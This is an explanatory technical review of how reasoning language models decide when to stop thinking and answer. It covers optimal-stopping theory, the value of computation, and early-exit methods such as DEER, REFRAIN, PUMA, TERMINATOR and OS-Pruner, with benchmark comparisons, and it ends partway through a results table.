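# When a language model should stop reasoning or asking and give its answer

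## The choice between continuing and answering

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Longer traces help on hard problems, but they take more time and money, and they often continue after the model could have given the right answer. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) describes the surplus as restated arguments, checks of settled conclusions and side calculations of little use. The extra reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

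A model can also get information by drawing another sample, running a search, or asking the user a question. At each step, it can answer now or use more resources to gather information and answer later. A stopping policy is a rule for making this choice, either written by hand or learned from data. Its mathematics comes from the theory of optimal stopping, which developed in statistics in the 1940s, and from later AI research on how a program should allocate its own computation.

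### The state, the actions and the reward

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in general terms. The state consists of the question and everything the model has written or received from outside so far. At certain points, called checkpoints, the policy chooses between two actions. "Continue" adds another block of reasoning or another reply from outside, and "terminate" ends the process with an answer. If the policy reaches the horizon, which is the maximum number of steps, it has to answer.

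The model receives a reward only when it stops and answers. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even good intermediate steps receive no reward of their own, so a block of reasoning is valuable only for its effect on the final answer.

A model's provisional answer is the one it gives when someone cuts off its reasoning at a checkpoint. Researchers can grade provisional answers when they know the solutions. Ehab and colleagues, for example, interrupt recorded traces after every paragraph, make the model answer and grade the result. The solutions aren't available when a policy is in use, so it has to estimate how likely the provisional answer is to be right. Liu and colleagues point out that untrained models are poor at predicting their own success.

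Information from outside and information from the model's own reasoning enter the state in the same way, but Liu and colleagues distinguish them as "explicit" and "implicit". In their medical task, a policy reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient. After each exchange, it either waits for another or passes the conversation to a model that makes the diagnosis. If the patient has not yet mentioned a decisive symptom, more reasoning will not reveal it. A mathematics problem already contains the information needed to solve it, so reasoning adds no facts about the world, but it changes which answer the model can produce.

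Some tasks mix the two. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies a loop in which a model rewrites a program and a test suite scores the program on correctness, speed and memory use. Each round costs 0.25 to 1 cent, depending on the model.

### Two ways of charging for delay

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no penalty for delay, the policy can continue to the horizon whenever doing so makes a right answer even slightly more likely. There are two standard ways to penalize delay.

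Liu and colleagues multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, a number of at most 1, once for every step. A policy that stops at step t and gives an answer of quality r earns γ^t · r. With γ = 0.9, a right answer after three steps is worth about 0.73.

Ehab and colleagues give the policy a reward of A − λL, where A is the accuracy of the answer, L is the number of tokens generated, and λ is the penalty per token. They interpret λ as the gain in expected accuracy that would justify one more token. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they trained policies with λ set to zero and to values from 0.000001 to 0.0001. That model's full traces averaged 5,182 tokens on their validation questions, so the average penalty for a full trace is about 0.005 at the lowest positive λ and 0.52 at the highest, which is more than half the reward for a correct answer. The choice of λ depends on how much accuracy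 the user would give up for speed, not on any fact about the model.

A discount reduces the expected value of an answer more when the answer is likely to be right, while a per-token penalty reduces it by the same amount whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

### The rule for stopping

The Bellman recursion finds the best policy by working backwards from the horizon. Let A(s) be the probability that the provisional answer in state s is right, and let V(s, k) be the best expected reward from state s when at most k more blocks are allowed. The next block has n tokens and leads to a new state s′. Because s′ is not known in advance, the recursion takes an expectation E over its possible values.

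```
V(s, 0) = A(s)
V(s, k) = max{ A(s),  E[ V(s′, k − 1) − λ·n ] }
```

When no blocks are left, the model must answer. When blocks remain, every policy either stops immediately or uses the next block and then follows some policy from the resulting state. The best policy is therefore either to stop immediately or to use the next block and then act optimally, whichever is better. *STARE* (2026), which studies agents that gather evidence from long videos, applies the same argument to external information.

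The second term inside the maximum is the continuation value. The optimal rule is to stop when A(s) is at least as large as this value and to continue otherwise. The rule leaves out tokens already used because they would reduce both sides equally. With discounting, the second term becomes γ · E[V(s′, k − 1)], and the rule is otherwise unchanged.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. The provisional answer is right with probability 0.6, and each further block of reasoning carries a penalty of 0.06. At the highest penalty Ehab and colleagues used, a block is 600 tokens. The first block leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, the model has confirmed its approach, its answer is right with probability 0.9, and more reasoning would not raise that probability. In the other, it has found a flaw and dropped its old answer but has not yet completed a new one, so an answer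 given then would be right with probability only 0.4. A second block would complete the repair and raise the probability to 0.7.

If the policy looks only one block ahead, it stops. The average accuracy after the block is 0.65, but subtracting the penalty for continuing leaves 0.59, which is less than the 0.6 expected from answering now.

The full recursion works backward from the last decision. In the 0.4 state, stopping is worth 0.4 and a second block is worth 0.7 − 0.06 = 0.64, so the policy should continue, and the state is worth 0.64. The 0.9 state is worth 0.9. Continuing from the start is therefore worth the average of 0.9 and 0.64, minus 0.06 for the first block. This is 0.77 − 0.06 = 0.71, so the policy continues.

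| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.60 |
| One block, then answer | 0.59 |
| Two blocks, then answer | 0.68 |
| One block, then a second only from the 0.4 state | 0.71 |

The fixed plan of two blocks falls 0.03 short of the best plan because half the time it runs a block that changes nothing. The larger gap, between 0.59 and 0.71, is the value of being able to decide again after the first block. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which treats agents that can pay to escalate a task, calls this the option value of continuing. Another token may make escalation unnecessary, and a one-step lookahead rule leaves out that possibility.

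The two methods disagree whenever a block costs between 0.05 and about 0.13. In that range, the policy stops if it looks only one block ahead but continues if it uses the full recursion. They also disagree when a discount of 0.9 per block replaces the cost, since continuing is then worth 0.585 with the one-block lookahead and 0.69 with the full recursion.

### The value of a computation

The idea of deciding whether more thinking is worthwhile is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much each would improve the eventual decision. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the idea to a program for the board game Othello, treating each search step as a decision in its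 own right. The method in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) is to keep performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive net value, then make the best move. Russell's refined version won six games out of eight against a standard search six moves deep, while examining about one sixtieth as many positions.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) follows Russell and Wefald in defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When the only choice is whether to continue, this is the continuation value minus A(s). At the start of the example it is 0.71 − 0.60 = 0.11. Recent work on language models has adopted this vocabulary. *MetaCtrl* (2026), for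 example, describes overthinking as a failure of "resource-rational metareasoning", where metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason.

Exact values take a lot of computation to find, because every possible future leads to further possible futures. Russell and Wefald therefore made a single-step assumption, which they called "untenable in general", and had their program value each computation as if it were the last.

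In a test case from Callaway and colleagues, an agent must predict whether a share price will go up or down, and it earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Each deliberation deducts a little from its score and returns one noisy vote for "up" or "down". If the agent starts with no leaning and the first vote is "up", its prediction is right with probability 2/3. A second vote cannot reverse that prediction, since another "up" confirms it and a "down" only makes a tie, so the average chance of being right stays at 2/3. The one-step rule therefore stops, however small the deduction. Two more votes can reverse the prediction, and they raise the chance of being right to 0.70. Callaway and colleagues trained a policy that weighs the one-step value together with the value of perfect information. It scored 20% better than the one-step rule on average, over the range of deductions at which the best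 policy takes more than one vote, and never fell more than about 5% short of the exact optimum.

The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it continues, the optimal policy continues too. The policy is free to stop after one more block, so the value of continuing is never lower than the one-step estimate. A decision to stop under the one-step rule is safe only if the rule would also stop in every state that could follow. They also prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, certainty could add at most 0.4, so even with a distant horizon the optimal policy would run fewer than seven blocks on average.

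Looking one step ahead is enough when returns diminish, that is, when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Code refinement seems to be such a case. Hammar and colleagues ran three models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks and found most of the improvement in the first three or four rounds. Their loop keeps the best program so far, so the score cannot fall. Under these conditions, they prove that the whole recursion reduces to one score threshold that is the same in every round. It equals the one-step threshold, because only one step remains in the last round. On 50 fresh tasks, using this threshold did better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six, at every weighting of quality against cost that they tried. However, the proof treats a fitted curve as exact, and the policy relies on a test suite for the true score in each round. A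 model working on a mathematics problem has no such score.

Further reasoning can also make a model's answer worse. The classical theory assumed that the value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative, because an agent can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents built on language models. What a model has written stays in its context and affects what it writes next, so bad reasoning is hard to ignore. The recursion does not need the assumption. If further reasoning lowers expected accuracy, it also lowers the continuation value, which favors stopping.

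### Ready answers and hopeless questions

The condition for stopping can hold whether the provisional answer is good or bad. The answer may be right with probability 0.95, which leaves too little room for improvement to justify another block. Or it may be right with probability 0.05, with no prospect of a better one. The policy should stop in both cases, but the user gets a useful answer only in the first.

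Some signals look the same whether the model has found the answer or is stuck. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) criticize rules that stop once the provisional answer stays the same from step to step, because a model can be stuck on a wrong answer as steadily as on a right one. They use two thresholds on the model's confidence. If confidence reaches the upper threshold, reasoning stops because the answer looks ready. The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, and if confidence is below it, reasoning stops because the question looks too hard.

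In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activations to predict whether its current answer is right, whether its answer will be right at the natural end of the trace, whether a right answer will appear at any later checkpoint, and whether the current answer will match the one at the end. The model should keep reasoning if its current answer is probably wrong but a right one is likely later, and stop at once if its current answer is probably right but likely to change by the end.

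A problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether a model has any chance of solving it. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each of a set of competition problems 16 times. They called a problem unsolvable for that model if all 16 attempts failed. The model used nearly as many tokens on these problems as on those it solved in only some attempts. After training that rewarded it for giving up on the unsolvable problems, it used 92% fewer tokens on them and 30% fewer on the problems it could sometimes solve. The label is approximate, because a model that solves a problem 17% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

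The same imbalance in token use appears in larger models. *Beyond Accuracy*, a February 2026 paper on reasoning efficiency, reports that GPT-5 used 86% more tokens when it was wrong than when it was right, and o3 used 67% more. Not all of the extra tokens are wasted, since hard questions take longer to answer and models also get them wrong more often.

Giving up can be a separate action. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any token for a fixed reward, representing the value of a fallback such as a human expert or a stronger model. This adds a third term to the maximum in the recursion. With a fallback worth 0.3, the policy abstains on the question with a 0.05 chance of a correct answer and answers the one with a 0.95 chance. If the fallback is worth nothing, abstaining is never better than guessing.

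Their rule abstains when the estimated chance that the finished trace will be correct falls below the value of the fallback. On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 was correct 16% of the time. When the rule abstained on 90% of cases, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. However, the estimate assumes that a trace allowed to continue will run to its end, so it ignores the option of stopping later. Davidov and colleagues show that waiting until a fixed point to judge can do better when traces that look weak early on recover.

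## The view that a settled answer is reason enough to stop

Many early-exit methods assume that once a model's provisional answer has settled, more reasoning uses tokens and rarely improves the answer. They treat a settled answer as a sign that the continuation value is low, instead of estimating that value.

### How far models reason past their answers

On mathematics problems, provisional answers typically stop changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps. This finding led to an early-exit method called Answer Convergence. Other measurements show a similar or larger share of reasoning coming after the answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the step where the correct answer first appears.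 The median was 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* cites a ByteDance research example in which a model had the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more, mostly checks and restatements.

All of these figures depend on hindsight. A researcher who knows the final answer can find where it first appears, but a stopping policy has only the text up to that point, which doesn't show whether the answer will change. Some of the later tokens also check the answer and could have caught an error. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on savings than to a measure of waste.

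Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, cut recorded reasoning traces at various points and made the model answer from there. They used a 14-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. For about 75% of the problems, at least one cut gave a correct answer, and for 36.7% a cut in the first half was enough. The model solved a few problems only when its trace was cut. Stopping every trace at its best point would have reduced computation by 40% and raised accuracy by 11%. No stopping rule can be expected to achieve that gain, because finding the best point requires knowing the correct answer, and trying several cuts gives the model several chances to be right.

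Further reasoning can also overturn a correct answer. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) shows a model that finds the right answer and then makes a small calculation error while verifying it. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), the chance that a model's answer was still correct fell quickly after its first correct provisional answer and levelled off near 0.2 after about 100 more steps.

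That doesn't mean models lose four out of five correct answers. Traces that continue for another 100 steps probably come from hard questions, where the first correct answer may have been a lucky guess. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) warns about a similar selection effect. Models tend to finish easy problems early and correctly, so accuracy among the remaining traces can fall even if no individual answer gets worse.

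### How to get a provisional answer

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning), gets its provisional answers in four steps:

1. The model reasons until it produces a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach.
2. The program replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer.
3. The model writes a short answer, and the program records the probability of each token.
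4. If the answer passes a test, the program ends the reasoning and the model writes up its solution. If not, the program deletes the trial answer and the model resumes from where it was.

Other methods put checkpoints at paragraph breaks or at fixed intervals. Deleting the trial answer keeps it from influencing later reasoning, but the model still has to generate it. Min and colleagues counted the trial-answer tokens when they retested several methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, DEER made an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model generate more than four times as many tokens as it did without interruption.

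### Probability, entropy and agreement

DEER's test uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. For each of the n tokens, it takes the probability p of the likeliest token v:

```
C = (1/n) · Σ_t  max_v p_t(v)
```

The model stops when C exceeds a threshold the developer chose. Because C is an average, it can be high even when one token has a low probability. If nine tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.30, C is 0.92, although one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Min and colleagues instead use the geometric mean, which is 0.88 in this case.

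Yang and colleagues first tested DEER on four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, where it shortened the output by 30–43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The published version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 11 models and 10 benchmarks, in which DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1–80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0%.

The accuracy gains from early exit depend partly on the baseline. In the 2025 tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 with full reasoning and 33.3% with DEER. Min and colleagues measured the same model at 50.0% with full reasoning and 40.0% with DEER. A tighter length limit in the 2025 tests might explain the difference, since early exit would then let the model answer some problems before it reached the limit.

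Entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and is zero when one answer has all of it. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, convert it to a certainty score, 1 − H/log K, where K is the number of options. With four options, a leading answer at 0.9 and the rest equally likely, the score is about 0.69, just below the 0.70 at which their policy stops. In a controlled comparison on identical traces, this rule cut running time by 34% and lost two correct answers out of 768 questions. The threshold is not a probability of being right, as they note, because a model can concentrate its probability on a wrong option.

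A method can check whether answers agree without access to the model's probabilities. Answer Convergence stops when successive provisional answers match, and a related method, Dynasor, combines agreement with a check on certainty. Min and colleagues compared these two methods with DEER and their own method, PUMA, on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, followed by the change in total tokens.

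| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% (−81.9%) | 21.9% (−83.7%) | 23.2% (−90.9%) |
| Dynasor | 45.9% (−36.6%) | 58.3% (+4.7%) | 79.7% (−3.0%) |
| DEER | 57.9% (−21.5%) | 61.2% (+30.7%) | 81.3% (−22.4%) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (−35.6%) | 64.7% (−20.1%) | 82.5% (−28.2%) |

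Answer Convergence saves the most tokens and loses most of the accuracy on the strongest model. Requiring more trial answers in a row to match does not necessarily help. When Zheng and Chen required ten, their model scored 41% on ProofWriter, a set of logic questions, compared with 81% when they let it reason for up to 1,024 tokens before making it answer. Successive trial answers come from nearly the same text, so ten that match are much weaker evidence than ten independent solutions that agree.

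High probability has a similar problem. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that, for these models, DEER requires the marker that ends reasoning to follow the trial answer, as well as a high probability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the marker alone gave higher accuracy than probability alone.

The extra condition may explain why tests of DEER disagree so much. Min and colleagues, who used official code where it was available, found almost no loss of accuracy on Qwen3-30B. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Enough*, reimplemented DEER from its description and got 51.2% accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 91.4% for full reasoning.

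### Repetition in the reasoning

Sun and colleagues look for repetition in the trace instead. Their method, REFRAIN, stops when three conditions hold:

- An earlier step contains a phrase such as "the answer is".
- The current step contains a phrase that suggests reflection, such as "let me double check" or "alternatively".
- The current step closely resembles an earlier one.

A small language model turns each step into a vector, and the program compares steps by the cosine similarity between their vectors. A bandit algorithm, which tries several options and favors those with the best recent results, chooses a similarity threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 for each question. Its reward is the probability that the answering model assigns to its own answer, minus a penalty for length, so the algorithm works without reference solutions.

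With Qwen3-8B, REFRAIN used 39% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy went from 91.4% to 91.2%. Picking thresholds at random gave 88.4% accuracy and used slightly more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, REFRAIN used 21.5% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.1%. The accuracy gain disappeared with two other prompt wordings, where full reasoning scored 61.1% and 59.6% and REFRAIN scored 61.1% and 59.1%. The token savings remained, so the evidence that REFRAIN saves tokens is better than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

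Sun and colleagues also describe individual cases. When asked where adults use glue sticks, the model with full reasoning switched from offices to classrooms and got the question wrong, while REFRAIN stopped at "office". In another case, the longer trace lost a mark only because it left out the subscript showing that 52 was in base 8. REFRAIN failed on a geometry problem because it stopped at 62° before applying a constraint that leads to the correct answer, 28°.

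Min and colleagues argue that having an answer ready is different from having finished the reasoning, so PUMA requires both before stopping. It prompts for a trial answer only after a small model flags a step that repeats the previous one. It then stops the reasoning if the answer's probability is above 0.98, the answer at the next flagged step is the same, and the probability has not dropped by more than 0.03. A separate fallback ends long traces that keep repeating themselves.

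Across five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average, even after counting the tokens used for trial answers. Its average accuracy was slightly above that of full reasoning, but much of the gain on the three models in the table came from AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, all three models scored slightly lower than with full reasoning.

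### Learn-to-Stop and other hidden-state classifiers

A hidden-state classifier reads the model's internal activations, so it can use information that doesn't appear in the text or in the answer's probability. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one of the simpler designs, a small neural network that predicts whether the provisional answer is correct.

Learn-to-Stop was developed alongside Answer Convergence. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. This lets it follow how the activations change over the trace, whereas a simpler classifier would process each checkpoint separately. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, place it among the methods that get their labels from consistency. These methods usually cut a completed trace at successive checkpoints, collect a provisional answer at each, and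 label the first checkpoint whose answer matches the model's final answer as the place to stop. In use, the classifier ends reasoning once its predicted probability passes a threshold set on separate data.

The model's current answer can match its final answer before it has worked anything out. On a question with four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time, and the resulting label trains the classifier to stop at a guess.

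Nagle and colleagues tested this kind of label with a simpler, linear classifier from a method called Thought Calibration. They trained one version to predict whether the current answer matches the final one, and another to predict whether the current answer is correct. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with its full reasoning. It scored 43.1% when the matching version decided when to stop, using 55% of the reasoning tokens, and 65.8% with the correctness version, using 82%. Stopping on a predicted match can therefore lower scores a lot on hard problems. The two versions stopped at very different lengths, though, so these results don't show which label is better for the same number of tokens.

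What a classifier predicts matters even if it is accurate. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* gives the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and lower it in the second, but a classifier that predicts only the eventual result gives both the same score.

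### TERMINATOR and the first appearance of the answer

TERMINATOR, the method that Nagle and colleagues propose, learns to recognize when the final answer has first appeared in the trace. They call that position the hindsight-optimal reasoning length:

```
HORL = min{ i : the first i tokens contain the first derivation of â }
```

Here â is the answer the model gives after its full trace, correct or not. The definition requires a derivation because the same number may appear earlier by coincidence, for example in an intermediate calculation.

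To build the training set, Nagle and colleagues sampled three traces per problem from collections of mathematics, coding and science questions, or about 110,000 traces for each model. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, extracted each final answer, searched the trace for its first derivation and checked the passage, trying again if the check failed. This worked on about 75% of Qwen3-8B's traces. The rest were longer, with a median of 5,691 tokens against 3,037, so the classifier was trained on fewer of the long traces where stopping is hardest. In a manual check of 30 labels on hard problems, 29 followed a real derivation.

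Every token before the labeled position gets a 0, and every token from there on gets a 1. The classifier is a copy of the language model's last layer with a small output layer on top. Nagle and colleagues train only the classifier to predict these labels, leaving the language model unchanged. As the model reasons, the classifier makes a prediction at every token, and the model stops reasoning when at least six of the last ten predictions are to stop.

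They tested it on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Ministral-3. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming tasks. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning: accuracy, tokens | TERMINATOR: accuracy, tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1%, 5,037 | 90.7%, 2,425 | 52% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4%, 14,499 | 69.4%, 10,970 | 24% |
| HumanEval | 94.9%, 3,792 | 95.7%, 2,716 | 28% |
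| GPQA | 58.0%, 8,594 | 55.7%, 7,543 | 12% |

On MATH-500, stopping early saves many tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Running time also fell, from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds per question on a sample of the problems. The tradeoff is worse on the harder benchmarks. On AIME, saving about a quarter of the tokens lowered accuracy by five points. Across all four benchmarks, average accuracy fell by about two points for both 14-billion-parameter models and by about six for the smaller Ministral model.

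The timing of the exits suggests why AIME is difficult for TERMINATOR. On MATH-500, it typically stopped six or seven tokens after the labeled position, about as fast as the voting rule allows. In the 34% of AIME traces where the answer arrived in the last fifth, it typically stopped before the answer appeared, because the classifier had wrongly detected a finished solution.

Nagle and colleagues also tried a version that predicts only at paragraph breaks. It kept 24% of the tokens and scored 61.9% on average, while the standard version kept 68% and scored 77.9%. They conclude that predictions at every token are necessary. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the paragraph version stopped so much earlier that it would probably have lost some accuracy anyway. It would be more informative to adjust the thresholds so that both versions use the same number of tokens.

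### What speaks for the view, and where it fails

These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can add an early-exit rule to an existing model, adjust the rule, or switch it off without risking the model's other abilities. DEER and REFRAIN need no training at all.

Nobody has to write solutions or grade answers to produce the labels for learned rules, but producing them still takes computing time. Nagle and colleagues spent about 1,416 GPU-hours collecting and labeling traces for one model, and they don't expect a classifier to transfer to another model family without further training. They estimate that the rule saves as much computing time as this took after about 200,000 questions, if traces run to 16,000 tokens and the rule saves 30%.

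The handwritten rules are also easy to inspect. If REFRAIN stops too soon, a developer can read the two similar steps and the phrase that triggered the stop. Hidden-state classifiers lack most of this advantage because they output a probability without a reason.

The most basic weakness of this view is that a model can also settle on a wrong answer, an objection Wang and colleagues raised against agreement rules. The same objection applies to rules based on repetition, high probability or low entropy. Even a perfect estimate of whether the current answer is right would not show what further reasoning could add.

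A second difficulty is choosing the threshold. Developers usually set it by hand or on a sample of questions, and the right value can change with the model and the task. Lowering TERMINATOR's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 on GPQA saved a further 27% of tokens but reduced accuracy by 4%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens, which the rule does not take into account. Calibration can tie a threshold to an error rate, but it requires data similar to the questions the model will face. Learned rules also depend on familiar data. A version of TERMINATOR trained only on coding problems cut only 4% of the tokens on GPQA.

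Labels built on the model's own final answer mark the wrong place to stop when the model abandons a correct answer, and better prediction cannot fix this. Suppose a trace reaches 12, which is correct, after 30% of its tokens, changes to 15 after 60%, and ends with 15. TERMINATOR's label is 0 at the correct answer and 1 from the first derivation of 15 onward. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would stop at 15. It would save 40% of the tokens but repeat the full trace's mistake, which an earlier exit could have prevented.

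## The view that stopping must weigh what more reasoning could bring

Suppose two reasoning traces have each reached a provisional answer with a 0.4 chance of being right. In one, the model has set up the correct equation and only has to solve it. In the other, it keeps returning to an approach that has already failed. A rule that stops once the chance of being right passes a threshold makes the same decision for both traces, whatever the threshold. It would be better to continue the trace with the equation and stop the one that is stuck.

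Ehab and colleagues built their stopping method, OS-Pruner, around this objection. The Bellman recursion compares the chance of being right with the continuation value, which changes from state to state. A correctness threshold replaces the continuation value with one fixed number. The objection applies both to hidden-state classifiers that predict correctness and to methods like DEER that use the probability of the answer's tokens.

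### A case where the threshold loses almost everything

Ehab and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much a threshold can lose. Let V(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, let π* be the best possible policy, and let π_γ be the policy that stops whenever the chance of being right is at least γ. Their Theorem 1 says that for any token price λ between 0 and 1 and any number K, however large, there is a stopping problem in which

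```
V(π*)  >  K · max over γ of V(π_γ)
```

This is true even if the threshold policy has the exact chance of being right at every checkpoint and uses the best possible γ.

The proof needs only two equally likely states, one good and one bad. In both, an answer given now is right with a small probability ε. Reasoning to the end takes one more token from the good state and always gives a right answer, but takes M more tokens from the bad state and always gives a wrong one. The policy's only decision is whether to stop now or run to the end.

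This example uses ε = 0.01, M = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, the highest penalty at which Ehab and colleagues trained a policy for their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Policy | Reward in the good state | Reward in the bad state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Continue in both | 0.9999 | −1 | about 0 |
| Continue only in the good state | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

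The chance of being right is the same in both states, so every threshold gives one of the top two rows. The best policy earns about 50 times as much. If ε is 0.001 instead, it earns about 500 times as much.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that language models often run into them. It also assumes that the best policy can tell the two states apart, whereas a real policy would have to do so from the text or the model's activations. The threshold policy in the proof is a weak baseline because it ignores length. Suppose the bad trace had a checkpoint after its first extra token, where its answer still had a 0.01 probability of being right. A threshold combined with a limit of one extra token would then earn almost the full 0.505. A policy could also give up on the question in the bad state, as the rule in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via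 E-processes* (2026) can do.

Some evidence suggests that further reasoning is much more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in some subjects than in others. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded traces from five models under ten early-stopping methods, though not OS-Pruner. They compared answers in traces where one method had stopped at a correct answer and others had stopped later. With gpt-oss-20b, 0.8% of the later answers were wrong on AIME 2026 and 3.6% on MATH-500, but 13% were wrong on GPQA Diamond. With R1-Qwen3-8B, 1.6% were wrong on MATH-500 and 21% on HaluEval, a test of factual errors.

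Some of these reversals are due to chance, because a model can give different answers from the same point. Nguyen and colleagues accounted for this by sampling eight answers at each of many random points. On average, accuracy still fell between earlier and later points, but by only about 1.2 percentage points more than chance would explain. For most of the ten methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. This is consistent with the objection, but a rule that overestimates correctness would also stop too early.

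The text of a trace can give some indication of whether more reasoning will help. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses the amount, timing and clustering of a model's backtracking to identify which long traces will probably recover.

### How OS-Pruner learns when to stop

OS-Pruner learns the decision directly, without first estimating whether the answer is right. At the end of paragraph i, its policy gives a probability of stopping, π_i. The expected reward for a recorded trace of T paragraphs is

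```
R = Σ_i  [ Π_{j<i} (1 − π_j) ] · π_i · (A_i − λ·L_i)
```

The product in brackets is the probability of reaching paragraph i. A_i is 1 if the provisional answer at that point is right and 0 if not, and L_i is the number of tokens so far. If a trace has three checkpoints with stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the policy stops at them with overall probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If only the last two answers are right, its expected accuracy is 0.9.

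Ehab and colleagues grade the answer after every paragraph in advance, so they can calculate this sum exactly for any policy. Reinforcement learning normally needs fresh samples as the policy changes, but they reuse the same recorded traces throughout. Preparing the traces is the most compute-intensive step, and for about 40,000 competition problems it took between one and four days on four A100 GPUs, depending on the model. They left out traces that had not finished within 15,000 tokens, so the training data lacks the longest ones.

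Like TERMINATOR's classifier, the policy is a separately trained copy of the language model's final layers, in this case two, with a small output layer on top. When the model is in use, the policy runs once per paragraph and reuses the model's activations.

Training from scratch with a low penalty per token (λ) tends to fail because the policy gets stuck running nearly every trace to the end. Ehab and colleagues therefore start with a fairly high λ and lower it in stages. After each reduction, the policy lets traces run longer and accuracy rises.

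Ni and colleagues explain that the policy gets stuck because the training signal at a checkpoint is proportional to S·π·(1 − π), where S is the probability of reaching the checkpoint and π is the probability of stopping there. If π has fallen to 0.001, the product is below 0.001, so training hardly corrects even a bad decision. When they trained their own small classifier directly on the reward, it ended up either never stopping or always stopping.

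### OS-Pruner against threshold classifiers

Ehab and colleagues compared OS-Pruner with three rules that apply a fixed threshold to a trained classifier's output. Two of them use the same architecture as OS-Pruner. One predicts whether the current answer is right, and the other, their version of Answer Convergence, predicts whether the answer will stay the same until the end. The third rule, FlashThink, uses a separate 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.

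The table gives average accuracy and reasoning tokens over three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), MATH-500, and AIME 2024 and 2025 combined. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model already trained to reason briefly.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | DRPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
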